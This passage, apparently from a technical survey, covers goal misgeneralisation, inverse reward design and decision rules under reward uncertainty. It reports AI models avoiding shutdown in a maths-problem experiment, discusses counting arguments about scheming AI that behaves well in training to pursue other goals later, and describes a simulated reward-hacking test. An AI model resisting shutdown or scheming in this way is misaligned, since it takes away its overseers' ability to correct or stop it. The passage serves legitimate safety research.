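Krakovna and Kramar assume that training is equally likely to produce any of the compatible goals. The proof still holds if some goals are likelier than others, as long as each goal is as likely as the versions of it made by swapping the rewards of unvisited states.

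### Whether compatible goals are equally likely

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, rejects this assumption. If you came across someone's unattended pet albino snake, you could steal it, kill it, use it to scare children or walk away. Adding more bad options would hardly make you less likely to walk away, because you have learned about theft and cruelty from other cases. Thorstad argues that trained networks also learn to represent features such as snakes and theft, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. It may similarly recognise a shutdown request in an unfamiliar setting. If so, what it learned in training makes some rewards for unvisited states much more likely than others, and a goal and its swapped version are no longer equally probable.

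This is a good reason not to use n/(n + 1) as a forecast for real systems, but it doesn't show whether the learned features lead to the correct behaviour. The CoinRun agent also applied what it had learned to new levels, but it had learned to move to the right. Thorstad accepts that current training may include too little experience of shutdown requests, and points out that the theorem provides no evidence either way.

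In the flight example, the assistant's choice depends heavily on how training selects among the goals that fit. With a = 5, any b from 0 to 6 fits the training menu. On the test menu, the assistant buys E, the better flight, if b is above 2. If all values of b from 0 to 6 are equally likely, the chance of buying E is 4/6, or 67 per cent. If all values of b² from 0 to 36 are equally likely, the chance is 32/36, or 89 per cent. If training leaves b at zero unless something pushes it away, the assistant buys D. Nothing in the training menu supports one of these three assumptions over the others.

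Krakovna and Kramar's result is one of several counting arguments. In the general form given in *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, then an X is much more likely. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, criticise a version from Joe Carlsmith's report on scheming. A scheming AI behaves well during training in order to pursue other ends later. In that version, almost any long-term goal could motivate scheming, while an AI that earns high reward without scheming needs a fairly specific goal, so training is more likely to produce a schemer.

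Belrose and Pope respond that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. Their example is a network trained on 992 problems in adding four-digit numbers. Nearly all the functions that get those problems right are useless on the other 100 million or so, so counting functions would lead us to expect the network to fail on them. In practice, such networks do generalise. Networks can also represent the bad solutions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained some that were almost perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data. These lay close to the network that ordinary training found, which was 98.5 per cent accurate on new data.

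Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour one. The resulting probabilities depend on how one divides up the possibilities, as with b and b². They also doubt that a network contains a separate goal that training could pick at random. They think it learns many habits that apply in particular contexts, and that people may then summarise its behaviour as pursuing a goal. The disagreement between CoinRun's actor and critic fits this view quite well. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

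The strongest replies abandon the equal weighting. In the discussion of the essay, Evan Hubinger argues for counting the settings of a network's parameters. Simple functions correspond to many more settings than complicated ones, so this count correctly predicts that networks generalise. Steven Byrnes adds that the count can still favour bad goals, because a specification that leaves the goal to chance is shorter than one that requires helpfulness. He also argues that almost every goal is compatible with training for an AI capable of long-term planning and deception, since giving the right answers now is the best way for it to achieve its goal later. He grants that such an AI is far beyond the CoinRun agents, and that deception takes extra computation, which counts against it.

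Another participant asks what counting the possible goals adds once simplicity determines how probable each one is. Even when the coin is moved in 2 per cent of CoinRun's training levels, an astronomical number of strange goals would still fit the training data, but the agents mostly learned to go for the coin. Defenders of the counting argument answer that any reasonable weighting still puts most of the probability on goals that people wouldn't want.

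The critics are right about the equal weighting, and the defenders largely concede this. But the addition example tests the network on more problems of the same kind. An agent that always runs right would also pass such a test if the new levels had the coin at the end. The dispute is about environments where the goals that fit training lead to different behaviour, and only experiments can show which of those goals training tends to produce.

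### Which goals training favours

A learning method's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn substitute goals that rely on simpler features or provide more frequent feedback than the intended goal. Keys are one such substitute, since the agent comes across them on the way to the reward. When the researchers trained an agent to find a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so colour mattered more than shape.

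In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied such preferences on a larger scale. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, then trained some of the agents a second time with a different object. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 runs per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

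The agents' choices were fairly consistent, although nothing in training required this. Brown and Young fitted a score to each object, and the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice for about 90 per cent of the pairs held back from the fitting. Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour, the reverse of the result with the yellow gem. Both experiments used image-processing networks and the same learning algorithm in mazes, so a bias found in one environment may not hold even in a similar one.

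To explain the choices, Brown and Young use a model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training increases these values until the target object is worth a fixed amount. Each feature has a salience, which determines how quickly its value grows. In the simplest version, a feature's share of the increase is proportional to the square of its salience. Suppose all values start at zero, the agent trains on a red cross until the cross is worth 1, and "cross" is twice as salient as "red". Then "cross" gets 4/5 of the value and "red" gets 1/5. Any other split that adds up to 1 would fit the training equally well. This is the same ambiguity as between the penalty on stops and the penalty on the small airline, and here the learning rule determines which split the agent learns.

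In the model, early training also affects what the agent learns later. Suppose the same agent next trains on a black cross, and "black" is as salient as "red". The black cross is already worth 0.8 because of its shape, so only 0.2 is left to learn. "Black" receives a fifth of that, or 0.04, compared with 0.2 if the agent had started with the black cross. "Red" keeps its value of 0.2 although it is no longer useful. Brown and Young likewise found that in the trained agents, values from the first stage persisted and features the agent already valued kept new ones from gaining much value.

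Their full model also allows training on one feature to change the value of another. It uses the same 57 adjustable numbers for all 298 agents, whose networks have 4.8 million parameters each. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of those with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so the order seems to explain only a small part of the differences. The study covers just one kind of network, one learning algorithm and one family of mazes, with a single training run for each combination.

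For language models, the evidence is much less direct. Belrose and Pope expect neural networks to be biased against scheming, because networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input does, while a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. They argue this from general properties of networks and don't test it on scheming.

Thorstad discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues that comes closer to the shutdown case. They gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown and continued 88 to 95 per cent of the time. Telling the models to comply with shutdown reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later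 tested three leading models and found that the resistance disappeared when the instructions also explained how to comply.

These results don't fit well with a goal picked at random, which would not depend so closely on how a request is worded. They also show less reliable carry-over than Thorstad's snake example suggests, since the models needed explicit instructions. Completing the task and accepting shutdown may not have conflicted often enough in training to determine which should take priority.

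### Training for minimax regret

If designers can't predict which goal an agent will learn, they can try to include levels in which the wrong goals fail. In CoinRun, researchers did this by moving the coin in 2 per cent of levels, but they already knew what the agent might confuse with the coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find such levels without knowing the wrong goal in advance.

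A distinguishing level is one where an agent can pursue the wrong goal perfectly and still do badly by the true one. Let α be the share of these levels in training, and scale the rewards so that the total for any level lies between 0 and 1. An agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere does as well as possible on the ordinary levels and falls short by at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average is at most α below the best possible. In practice, training stops at some policy within a small distance ε of the best average. The paper's first theorem states that if α is no larger than ε, this policy may pursue the wrong goal. If a share β of the levels it meets later are distinguishing, and it falls short by more than C on each of them, its average there will be more than βC below the best possible. The theorem shows that this failure is possible, but whether it happens depends on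 the learning method's inductive bias.

Minimax-regret training adds an adversary that chooses levels to maximize the agent's regret, while the agent trains to minimize that maximum. An agent that can see which level it is in could in principle behave optimally in all of them, so the lowest achievable maximum regret is zero. The second theorem follows directly. If training gets within ε of this minimum, the agent's expected regret is at most ε on every mixture of the available levels, including whichever mixture it meets after release. Conversely, any agent with this guarantee must be within ε of the minimum. The minimax-regret criterion can also guide planning under an uncertain reward.

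In the flight example, suppose one menu in a hundred looks like the choice between D and E, and the assistant always buys D. Each of those purchases loses Alice a dollar, but the average loss across all purchases is only a cent, which ordinary training might never correct. An adversary would show the assistant the menu with D and E every time, raising the average loss to a dollar.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three grid worlds with a mouse in a maze. Cheese usually lies in the top left corner in the first world and on a dish in the second. The third has 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels, and 10 keys and 3 chests in distinguishing ones. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried none. The standard method draws levels from a fixed mixture. One of the two regret-based methods stores levels on which the agent's regret seems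 high and trains on them again. The other, ACCEL, also makes random changes to the stored levels.

With the standard method, agents learned the wrong goal unless distinguishing levels made up about 10 per cent of training for the corner and the keys, or 1 per cent for the dish. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods worked at 1 per cent, and some worked well below that. In the dish maze, when distinguishing levels were very rare, 1.5 billion steps of standard training still achieved less than most regret-based methods did in 200 million. The regret-based runs took about twice as much computing time per training step.

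The experiments fell short of the theorem mainly because the adversary has to estimate regret. The best possible result for a level is unknown, so the adversary takes the best result any agent has achieved on it during training and subtracts the current agent's average. In levels with many keys and few chests, a good result rarely happens by chance, so the estimate is too low and the adversary overlooks the levels that matter. In the keys-and-chests game, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than standard training. When given the exact best result instead, ACCEL worked in all three games, even with only 1 distinguishing level in 100,000.

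The adversary also needs a way to reach the distinguishing levels. When the original mixture contained none, ACCEL failed if its changes could move only the walls and the mouse, but succeeded if they could move the cheese too. The adversary must also maximise regret. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues had it minimise the agent's reward instead in the corner maze, most of the levels it stored were ones where the mouse couldn't reach the cheese, and the agents learned almost nothing, even on ordinary levels.

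The guarantee assumes that the training reward is correct in the distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in these unusual cases. If Alice's assistant trains on her proxy, with b = 0, the adversary calculates no regret when the assistant buys D and 2 dollars of regret when the assistant buys E. The adversary would keep presenting menus like this one until the assistant bought the overnight flight every time.

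## Inferring a distribution over rewards from the proxy

The adversary takes b = 0 as a statement of what Alice wants, but Alice approved this value only because it led to the right flight on one menu. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design for this situation. The agent treats the written reward as evidence about the true reward, given the environment the designer wrote it for, and infers a probability distribution over candidate rewards instead of a single reward function.

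The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a proxy that leads to behaviour with high true reward in the training environment. Inverse reinforcement learning makes a similar assumption about demonstrated behaviour, but here the agent observes a reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the inference to the way people interpret speech. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red concludes that others are not, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. Similarly, the agent compares the proxy with the other proxies the designer could have written.

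Marklund and colleagues, by contrast, assume in their model that the proxy is independent of the environment given the true reward. Under that assumption, knowing which flights were on the menu would not help the assistant interpret Alice's b = 0, whereas in inverse reward design the assistant can infer from the menu that b = 0 means very little.

### From a proxy to a posterior

The method needs these inputs:

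- the proxy the designer wrote;
- the training environment;
- the set of proxies the designer could have written;
- a model of how an agent behaves in that environment when given each proxy;
- the candidate true rewards, with a prior probability for each;
- the rationality parameter β, which says how reliably the designer chooses a good proxy.

Mindermann and colleagues point out that the candidates need not come from the same set as the proxies. Alice might write only rewards that depend on price and stops, while the assistant considers candidates that also depend on whether a flight is a red-eye.

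For each possible proxy v, the method first works out how an agent optimising v would behave in the training environment M. It records the average total of each feature in a list F(v). For a candidate with weights w, it multiplies each total by its weight and adds up the results. This sum, w·F(v), is the expected true reward of the behaviour if w is what the designer wants. The probability that such a designer writes v is proportional to the exponential of β times this sum:

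P(v | w, M) = exp(β w·F(v)) / Z(w).

The normalising constant Z(w) sums the same exponential over all the proxies the designer could have written, so the probabilities add up to 1. If β is 0, the designer picks a proxy at random. The higher β is, the less often the designer picks a proxy that leads to worse behaviour.

Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, which is the output of the method:

P(w | v, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·F(v)) / Z(w).

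In the flight example, suppose Alice could have written three proxies, each leading to a different flight on the training menu. The assistant knows that a = 5 and assigns equal prior probability to b = 0 and b = 3.

| Proxy Alice could have written | Flight it leads to | True cost if b = 0 | True cost if b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price and stops (a = 5, b = 0) | A | 7 | 10 |
| Price alone (a = 0, b = 0) | B | 11 | 14 |
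| Price and red-eyes (a = 0, b = 3) | C | 13 | 13 |

Alice wrote the first proxy. With β = 1, the probability that she would do so is e⁻⁷/(e⁻⁷ + e⁻¹¹ + e⁻¹³) = 0.980 if b is 0, and e⁻¹⁰/(e⁻¹⁰ + e⁻¹⁴ + e⁻¹³) = 0.936 if b is 3. The posterior is therefore 0.980/(0.980 + 0.936) = 0.51 for b = 0 and 0.49 for b = 3, so the assistant has learned almost nothing about red-eyes from the proxy.

The value b = 0 is slightly more likely because the model allows for mistakes by Alice. If b is 3, flight C is only 3 dollars worse than A, so Alice would have settled for C a little more often. Changing β makes little difference, because the probability of b = 0 never rises above 0.54.

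An assistant that takes the proxy literally assigns probability 1 to b = 0 and buys D from the test menu. Under the posterior, the probability that this purchase is a mistake is close to one half.

The same proxy is much more informative about stops. If the assistant instead knew that b = 0 and was unsure whether a was 0 or 5, the likelihoods would be 0.245 and 0.980, and the posterior for a = 5 would be 0.80.

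The numbers Alice wrote affect the posterior only through the behaviour they produce. If she had set a to 2 instead of 5, the assistant would still have bought A and drawn the same conclusions. This discards information if a designer chose some of the numbers with care. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) considers a different kind of error, in which each written weight has some chance of being wrong. If such errors are rare, most of the written weights are right, so the numbers themselves are evidence.

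### The normalising constant

The normalising constant Z(w) differs between candidates, so it can't be ignored here as it can in many Bayesian calculations. If the assistant left it out, it would compare e⁻⁷ with e⁻¹⁰ and conclude that b = 0 with a probability of 0.95. It would do so only because a higher b lowers the reward of every overnight flight, including flight B, which Alice turned down. Dividing by Z(w) corrects for this by comparing flight A with its alternatives under each candidate.

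Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that adding a fixed amount to a feature in every trajectory of the training environment leaves the posterior unchanged. The addition doesn't change the agent's behaviour, and it multiplies every exponential, in the numerator and in Z(w), by the same factor, which cancels.

This matters because the zero point of a feature is usually arbitrary. An engineer could record red-eyes as 0 and daytime flights as −1, instead of 1 and 0, without changing what b means. Flight A would then cost 7 under both candidates. Without Z(w), this recoding would lower the probability of b = 0 from 0.95 to 0.50, whereas with Z(w) the probability stays at 0.51.

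The constant is hard to calculate because the sum covers every proxy the designer could have written, and each term needs its own planning run to find out how an agent would behave. Alice had three possible proxies, but a designer setting 50 continuous weights has infinitely many.

One way round this is to draw a sample of proxies, plan once for each and add up the results. The assistant can reuse these runs for every candidate, since F(v) does not depend on w. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that including the candidate itself among the proxies helped, though it requires one extra planning run per candidate. It probably helps because a small sample can miss the behaviour the candidate ranks highest. Z(w) is then too small, and the designer's proxy looks like a better choice than it was.

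The other approximation replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over trajectories. It uses maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which applies the Boltzmann model to a demonstrator's choice of trajectory. The agent computes the average features of the behaviour that the proxy produces in training, then infers the reward as if it had seen β expert demonstrations with those average features. A larger β represents more trust in the designer. This version is also unaffected by shifts in the features.

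With three flights and β = 1, the approximation gives the same posterior as the original model, because each proxy leads to a different flight. The two diverge at higher values of β. With β = 100, the original model gives each value of b a probability of 0.50, since a highly reliable Alice would write a proxy leading to A in either case. The approximation gives b = 0 a probability of 0.99. It treats the proxy as a hundred demonstrations by someone who makes occasional mistakes and who would have chosen C about five times if b were 3. None of these demonstrations includes C, so the assistant becomes confident about b even though the menu provides little evidence about it.

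### One proxy per environment

A designer who needs one reward for several environments often finds that fixing the behaviour in one breaks it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate proxy for each environment and then combine them. They call this independent reward design. If each proxy depends only on the true reward and its own environment, the likelihoods multiply:

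P(w | v₁, …, v_N, M₁, …, M_N) ∝ P(w) × P(v₁ | w, M₁) × … × P(v_N | w, M_N).

Suppose Alice also writes a reward for a second training menu, which has a nonstop overnight flight for 5 dollars and a nonstop daytime flight for 6. Her reward includes a 2-dollar penalty for red-eyes, so the assistant buys the daytime flight. If her only alternative was a proxy leading to the overnight flight, then with β = 1 she chooses this proxy with probability 0.881 if b is 3 and 0.269 if b is 0. Multiplying by the likelihoods from the first menu gives 0.825 and 0.263, so the posterior for b = 3 rises to 0.76. Alice never has to reconcile her two rewards, which give red-eyes weights of 0 and 2.

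Ratner and colleagues compared this with ordinary joint design, in which a person tunes one reward for all the environments at once. In the first study, 30 people recruited online used sliders to set the reward weights for a grid-world navigation task. They tried both methods on the same five environments, always starting with independent design. The researchers had chosen a true reward and showed participants the path it produced, but not its weights. The researchers then measured regret on 100 new environments.

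The second study had 60 participants and used a simulated robot arm moving near a person, a vase and a table. The order of the methods varied. Across the two studies, independent design took 51.4 per cent less time on average and led to 69.8 per cent less regret. Participants also found it easier.

Part of that difference could come from the Bayesian inference, since the standard joint method used the proxy as written. The researchers therefore also ran inverse reward design on the joint proxies. This reduced regret in the grid world, but independent design still did better both there and with the robot arm.

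Further grid-world studies looked for conditions under which the advantage would disappear. Across easier and harder sets of environments and different numbers of them, independent design took 25.7 per cent less time and led to 43.6 per cent less regret on average. The gain depended on how well the task split into simpler parts:

- **Size of the compatible sets.** When many rewards produced the target path in each environment, independent design reduced regret significantly. When few did, each environment was nearly as hard to tune as the whole group, and the reduction was smaller and no longer statistically significant.
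- **Features per environment.** The task had five types of terrain. Independent design did better when each environment contained three or four of them, but about the same as joint design when each contained two or all five.
- **Number of environments.** The time saved was clear with five environments but not with three, seven or nine. Regret was still lower overall.

The first of these studies also found that environments with small compatible sets were harder for participants but led to lower regret later, because a reward that worked in them was more likely to be close to the true one. Regret was highest when the sets were large and overlapped a lot.

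All the participants knew exactly what behaviour to aim for. The studies therefore show that people find it easier to translate a known path into weights when they work on one environment at a time. They don't test whether working this way also makes it easier for designers to decide what the robot should do.

### Choosing the rationality parameter

As β grows, the designer's choice turns into a set of hard constraints. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows this for proxies and many other kinds of feedback, including demonstrations, comparisons and switching a robot off. In the limit, a candidate remains possible only if no other available proxy would have led to training behaviour that scores higher under that candidate. If the available proxies cover every relevant behaviour, the remaining candidates are the compatible set.

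Ties still affect the candid
ates' probabilities. A designer with a constant reward would write Alice's proxy only a third of the time, whatever β is, so the constant reward becomes less likely than candidates that clearly favour A.

A high β is dangerous if the designer has made a mistake. Suppose Alice would actually pay 8 dollars to avoid a red-eye. Flight A then costs her 15 dollars and C costs 13, so she should have written a proxy that leads to C. If the assistant starts with equal probabilities for b = 0, 3 and 8, its posterior probability for the true value, 8, is 29 per cent with β = 0.1, 6 per cent with β = 1 and 0.1 per cent with β = 3.

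Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) prove in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that after a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the person chose perfectly, the true reward still has the highest likelihood at any β, though others may tie with it. In simulations with demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. They recommend erring on the low side when a good estimate isn't available. They did not test proxies, but proxies follow the same formula.

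Setting β too low is also a mistake, because the assistant then learns little about stops even though the menu tested them. With β = 0.1, the posterior for a = 5 over a = 0 is only 0.58, compared with 0.80 for β = 1. The right value also depends on the units, so a β of 1 for costs in dollars corresponds to 0.01 for costs in cents.

Another way to estimate β is to give people a known reward, ask for feedback based on it and find the value that best explains their choices. Ghosal and colleagues tried this with seven people, who gave demonstrations using deliberately awkward controls and also compared pairs of trajectories. Using the fitted value improved what the system learned from the demonstrations and did not worsen what it learned from the comparisons. Ratner and colleagues' slider task would also work for estimating β in reward design, since the experimenters knew the true reward.

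However, β is a single number and can't capture every kind of mistake. In the simulations, fitting it helped when people were short-sighted, but not when they overestimated the chance of good outcomes.

### When designers repeat their mistakes

The observation model treats a bad proxy as an unlucky draw, and combining several proxies assumes the draws are independent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that real designers may make systematic errors. Suppose again that Alice's true b is 8, but red-eyes don't occur to her when she writes rewards. If she makes the same mistake on two menus like the first, multiplying the likelihoods reduces the posterior for b = 8 from 6 per cent to less than 1 per cent, although the second mistake adds no information.

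Booth and colleagues observed a habit of judging single steps, which is an error of this kind because it would affect all the rewards a person writes. They also found that designers can overfit a reward to a particular learning algorithm and its settings. The inference may then go wrong at its first step if it works out the behaviour with a different algorithm from the one the designer was watching.

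He and Dragan make the independence assumption even when the designer has to write a new proxy that works in all the environments so far. The assumption seems harder to defend in that case, because someone revising a reward would normally start from the previous version and keep any weight that hadn't caused trouble. In their other option, the designer writes a new proxy for the new environment alone, and so at least has a reason to start afresh.

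Proxies can also contradict each other. Suppose one candidate gives two proxies likelihoods of 0.98 and 0.001, and another gives them 0.002 and 0.97. The products are 0.00098 and 0.00194, so the posterior favours the second candidate by about two to one, although neither candidate explains both proxies. Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue that such a conflict should make the agent less certain. Their method generates demonstrations from a mixture of the behaviours that the two conflicting rewards produce, infers a reward from them, then repeats this with other mixtures. Following any reward in the resulting distribution is no worse, by the true reward, than following the worse of the two originals. This protects against one bad reward, but if both originals lead to the same bad behaviour, every reward in the distribution does too.

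The set of proxies the designer could have written is another assumption. If Alice never thought of penalising red-eyes, she could not have chosen the proxy that leads to C. Her choice of A over B is then equally likely under b = 0, 3 and 8, and the posterior for b = 8 should be one third, not 6 per cent. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied this problem for rewards inferred from demonstrations. In one grid world, a simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, and so crossed lava that a path ending elsewhere would have avoided. The robot assumed that the person had also considered the safer path, and learned a badly wrong reward. Other mismatches did no harm on average, and in some cases the robot did better than it would have with the correct set.

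These failures don't mean the model of the designer has to be exact. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that arbitrarily small errors in a model of human demonstrators can cause large errors in the inferred reward. In its experiments, though, the inferred reward consistently improved as the human model became more accurate.

When a language model designs the reward, Z(w) is easier to calculate because the automated loops in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* already include a training run for most or all of the proxies considered. But the system chooses between the proxies by a benchmark score or by another model's rating of images from the run, and both have systematic errors. In tests with a simulated humanoid robot, nine trained policies earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark reward, but human raters judged all nine unnatural.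 A scripted robot that hopped while facing backwards earned a similar score on a walking task. An inference that assumed the engineer had made the loop's choices would count such behaviour as something the engineer wanted.

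## Acting while candidate rewards disagree

Alice's assistant must buy a flight from the test menu, and its posterior probability is 0.51 for b = 0 and 0.49 for b = 3. D costs 4 + b and E costs 6, so D is better if b = 0 and E is better if b = 3. The assistant needs a decision rule to choose between them. Several reasonable rules lead to opposite purchases, and under some of them the purchase can change with how an engineer records red-eyes.

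### Averaging the candidates

The most familiar rule is to maximise expected reward. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the expected reward of a trajectory ξ is

E[w·φ(ξ)] = E[w]·φ(ξ),

because the features φ(ξ) don't depend on the weights. An agent that follows this rule therefore behaves exactly as if it were certain that the true weights were the posterior means. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reject the rule for this reason, since it throws away the uncertainty that the inference worked to recover.

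In the flight example, the mean of b is 0.49 × 3 = 1.47. D has an expected cost of 5.47, so the assistant buys D. It would also buy D if it knew that b was exactly 1.47.

There is still a good case for averaging because, if the posterior is right, no other rule has lower average regret. Buying D gives Alice a regret of 1 dollar with probability 0.49, or 0.49 dollars on average, while buying E gives her a regret of 2 dollars with probability 0.51, or 1.02 dollars on average. Averaging also responds to evidence. Alice's second training reward raised the probability of b = 3 to 0.76, which brings D's expected cost to 6.28 dollars and makes E the better purchase.

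The difficulty is with features that training never tested, because their mean weights depend only on the prior. Suppose a robot has never encountered lava, and under its prior every weight on lava from −10 to 10 is equally likely. The mean is zero, so the robot crosses lava as readily as bare floor. If the prior instead assigned a 5 per cent probability to a weight of −1,000, the robot would avoid lava. The designer can therefore build caution into the prior instead of the decision rule, but must first consider how bad an unfamiliar thing might be.

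The equation also assumes that the agent learns nothing more before it acts. If the assistant can first ask Alice about red-eyes, disagreement between the candidate rewards matters even if the assistant maximises expected reward, because her answer could change what it buys.

### Planning for the worst candidate

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a set of weights w₁, …, w_k from the posterior and look for the trajectory that does best under the least favourable of them:

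ξ* = argmax over ξ of minᵢ wᵢ·φ(ξ).

This version picks one worst candidate for the whole trajectory. Another picks a worst candidate separately at every time step:

ξ* = argmax over ξ of Σₜ minᵢ wᵢ·φ(sₜ),

where sₜ is the state at step t. The per-step version is more pessimistic. Suppose one candidate charges 4 points for mud and nothing for sand, while another charges 4 for sand and nothing for mud. A route across one square of each costs 4 under either candidate, but the per-step rule charges 8.

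Even so, the per-step version proved substantially more robust when Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the two. They attribute this to the agent having only a sample of the posterior. The per-step rule can be cautious about a terrain if one sampled candidate gives it a bad weight, whereas the whole-trajectory rule can be cautious about every terrain on a route only if a single candidate gives all of them bad weights. If each of three terrains has a bad weight in 10 per cent of candidates, independently of the others, a sample of 100 will almost certainly include a bad weight for each terrain, but the chance that it includes a candidate with all three is only about 10 per cent.

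The per-step rule is also easier to plan with, because it gives each state a fixed, pessimistic reward. With the whole-trajectory rule, the reward may not split into separate amounts for each state, so planning requires a different method, such as linear programming.

### Why the worst case needs a reference point

Buying a flight is a single step, so both versions give the same result. D costs at most 7 and E always costs 6, so the assistant buys E.

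But this choice depends on how the engineer recorded the flights. If red-eyes count as 0 and daytime flights as −1, as in the earlier recoding, D costs 4 under both candidates, while E costs 6 if b is 0 and 3 if b is 3. The highest possible cost is 4 for D and 6 for E, so the assistant buys D. Alice's preferences haven't changed, and the difference in cost between the flights is the same as before under each candidate. Averaging isn't affected, because D's expected cost is still 0.53 below E's.

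Worst-case planning compares a reward under one candidate with a reward under another, so it needs a common zero point, and the choice of zero can decide the outcome. If D is set to zero under both candidates, E is worth 2 dollars less than D in the worst case, so the assistant buys D. If E is set to zero instead, D is worth 1 dollar less than E in the worst case, so the assistant buys E. The assistant buys whichever flight is set to zero unless the other is better under every candidate.

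| What the assistant minimises | D | E | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 5.47 | 6 | D |
| Highest cost | 7 | 6 | E |
| Highest cost relative to D | 0 | 2 | D |
| Highest cost relative to E | 1 | 0 | E |
| Highest regret | 1 | 2 | D |

Minimax regret, in the last row, compares each flight with the best one available under the same candidate. Adding a constant to all the rewards under one candidate leaves the regrets unchanged, so the arbitrary choice of zero doesn't affect the result. Savage proposed the criterion in 1951, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues use it to choose training levels.

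Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points:

- **The initial state.** Every candidate gives the starting state a reward of zero, so an agent tends to stay where it is when the candidates disagree strongly about everything else. For the assistant, the initial state is having no ticket. The flights keep their original costs, and if it has to buy one, it buys E.
- **The behaviour from training.** Every candidate gives zero to the average features that the proxy produced in training. For the assistant, this means flight A, which costs 7 + b. D is 3 dollars cheaper than A under both candidates, while E is cheaper by 1 dollar if b is 0 and by 4 if b is 3. The assistant buys D.
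- **The other available trajectories.** The agent subtracts the logarithm of the sum of exp(w·φ(ξ)) over all trajectories. This number is slightly above the best reward available under w, so the result resembles minimax regret. The worst-case shortfalls are 1.31 for D and 2.13 for E, and the assistant buys D.

Using training behaviour as the reference worked best in their comparison. They attribute this to the similarity between training and test, since the agent could usually find a route like those it had taken before. They expect the right choice of reference to depend on the situation. Training behaviour is the wrong reference in the flight example, because the flight Alice approved in training was a red-eye. Flying overnight therefore counts as normal and the daytime flight as the gamble.

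A milder form of caution subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the expected reward. Suppose crossing an unfamiliar tile has an expected reward of 8 with a standard deviation of 3, while going around it always gives 5. An agent that plans with the expected reward alone crosses the tile. Subtracting two standard deviations lowers the value of crossing to 2, so the agent goes around. This rule also needs a reference point. With the original recording, D's cost has a standard deviation of 1.5 and E's has none, so subtracting even one standard deviation leads the assistant to buy E. With the other recording, only E's cost is uncertain, so the assistant buys D.

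Rules like these need a posterior over rewards, which most earlier methods could infer from demonstrations only in small environments. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar et al., 2026) approximates this posterior for larger tasks, including two Atari games, and tests policies that use uncertainty about the reward to avoid risk.

### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested worst-case planning in a grid world they call Lavaland, where a robot moves across dirt, grass and lava towards a target. The true reward favours reaching the target quickly and avoiding grass and lava. The designer writes a proxy reward for training maps that are 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test maps are 66.5 per cent dirt, 28.5 per cent grass and 5 per cent lava.

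In the first version, the robot has a feature for each type of terrain, including lava. Lava never occurs in training, so its weight is untested. The researchers drew the proxy at random. A robot that takes its proxy literally may drive straight across the lava on its way to the target. If the robot instead infers a posterior, some of the candidates it samples give lava a very low weight, so it plans a route around the lava.

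The second version imitates reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward in a way the designer didn't intend. The robot has two sensors, and each reports dirt, grass or target. They always agree in training, so the robot can't learn how the reward should be divided between them. On the test maps, one sensor reports lava as the target and the other reports it as grass. A robot that takes its reward literally may go to the lava if it is closer than the real target. A robot that plans for the worst case goes to the square that both sensors report as the target, because no division of the reward makes that square bad.

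These two versions are artificially easy, because someone has already defined features that can distinguish lava. In two harder versions, the robot receives only 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depends on the terrain. The designer wants rewards of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and forgets that lava might exist. In one version, the designer takes 1,000 examples of the three known terrains and fits a linear formula from the 50 numbers to the reward. In the other, the designer trains a classifier to recognise the three terrains and attaches the rewards to its output.

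The researchers measured the share of test runs in which the robot entered lava. They compared the literal robot with robots that approximated the posterior either by sampling proxies or by summing over trajectories. In the first two versions, robots that combined inference with worst-case planning avoided lava and the deceptive squares much more reliably than the literal robot. The results were similar with the linear formula, even though neither the designer nor the robot had a feature for lava. Lava produces unusual combinations of the 50 numbers, and the training terrains provide little evidence of their value, so some candidate rewards penalise them heavily.

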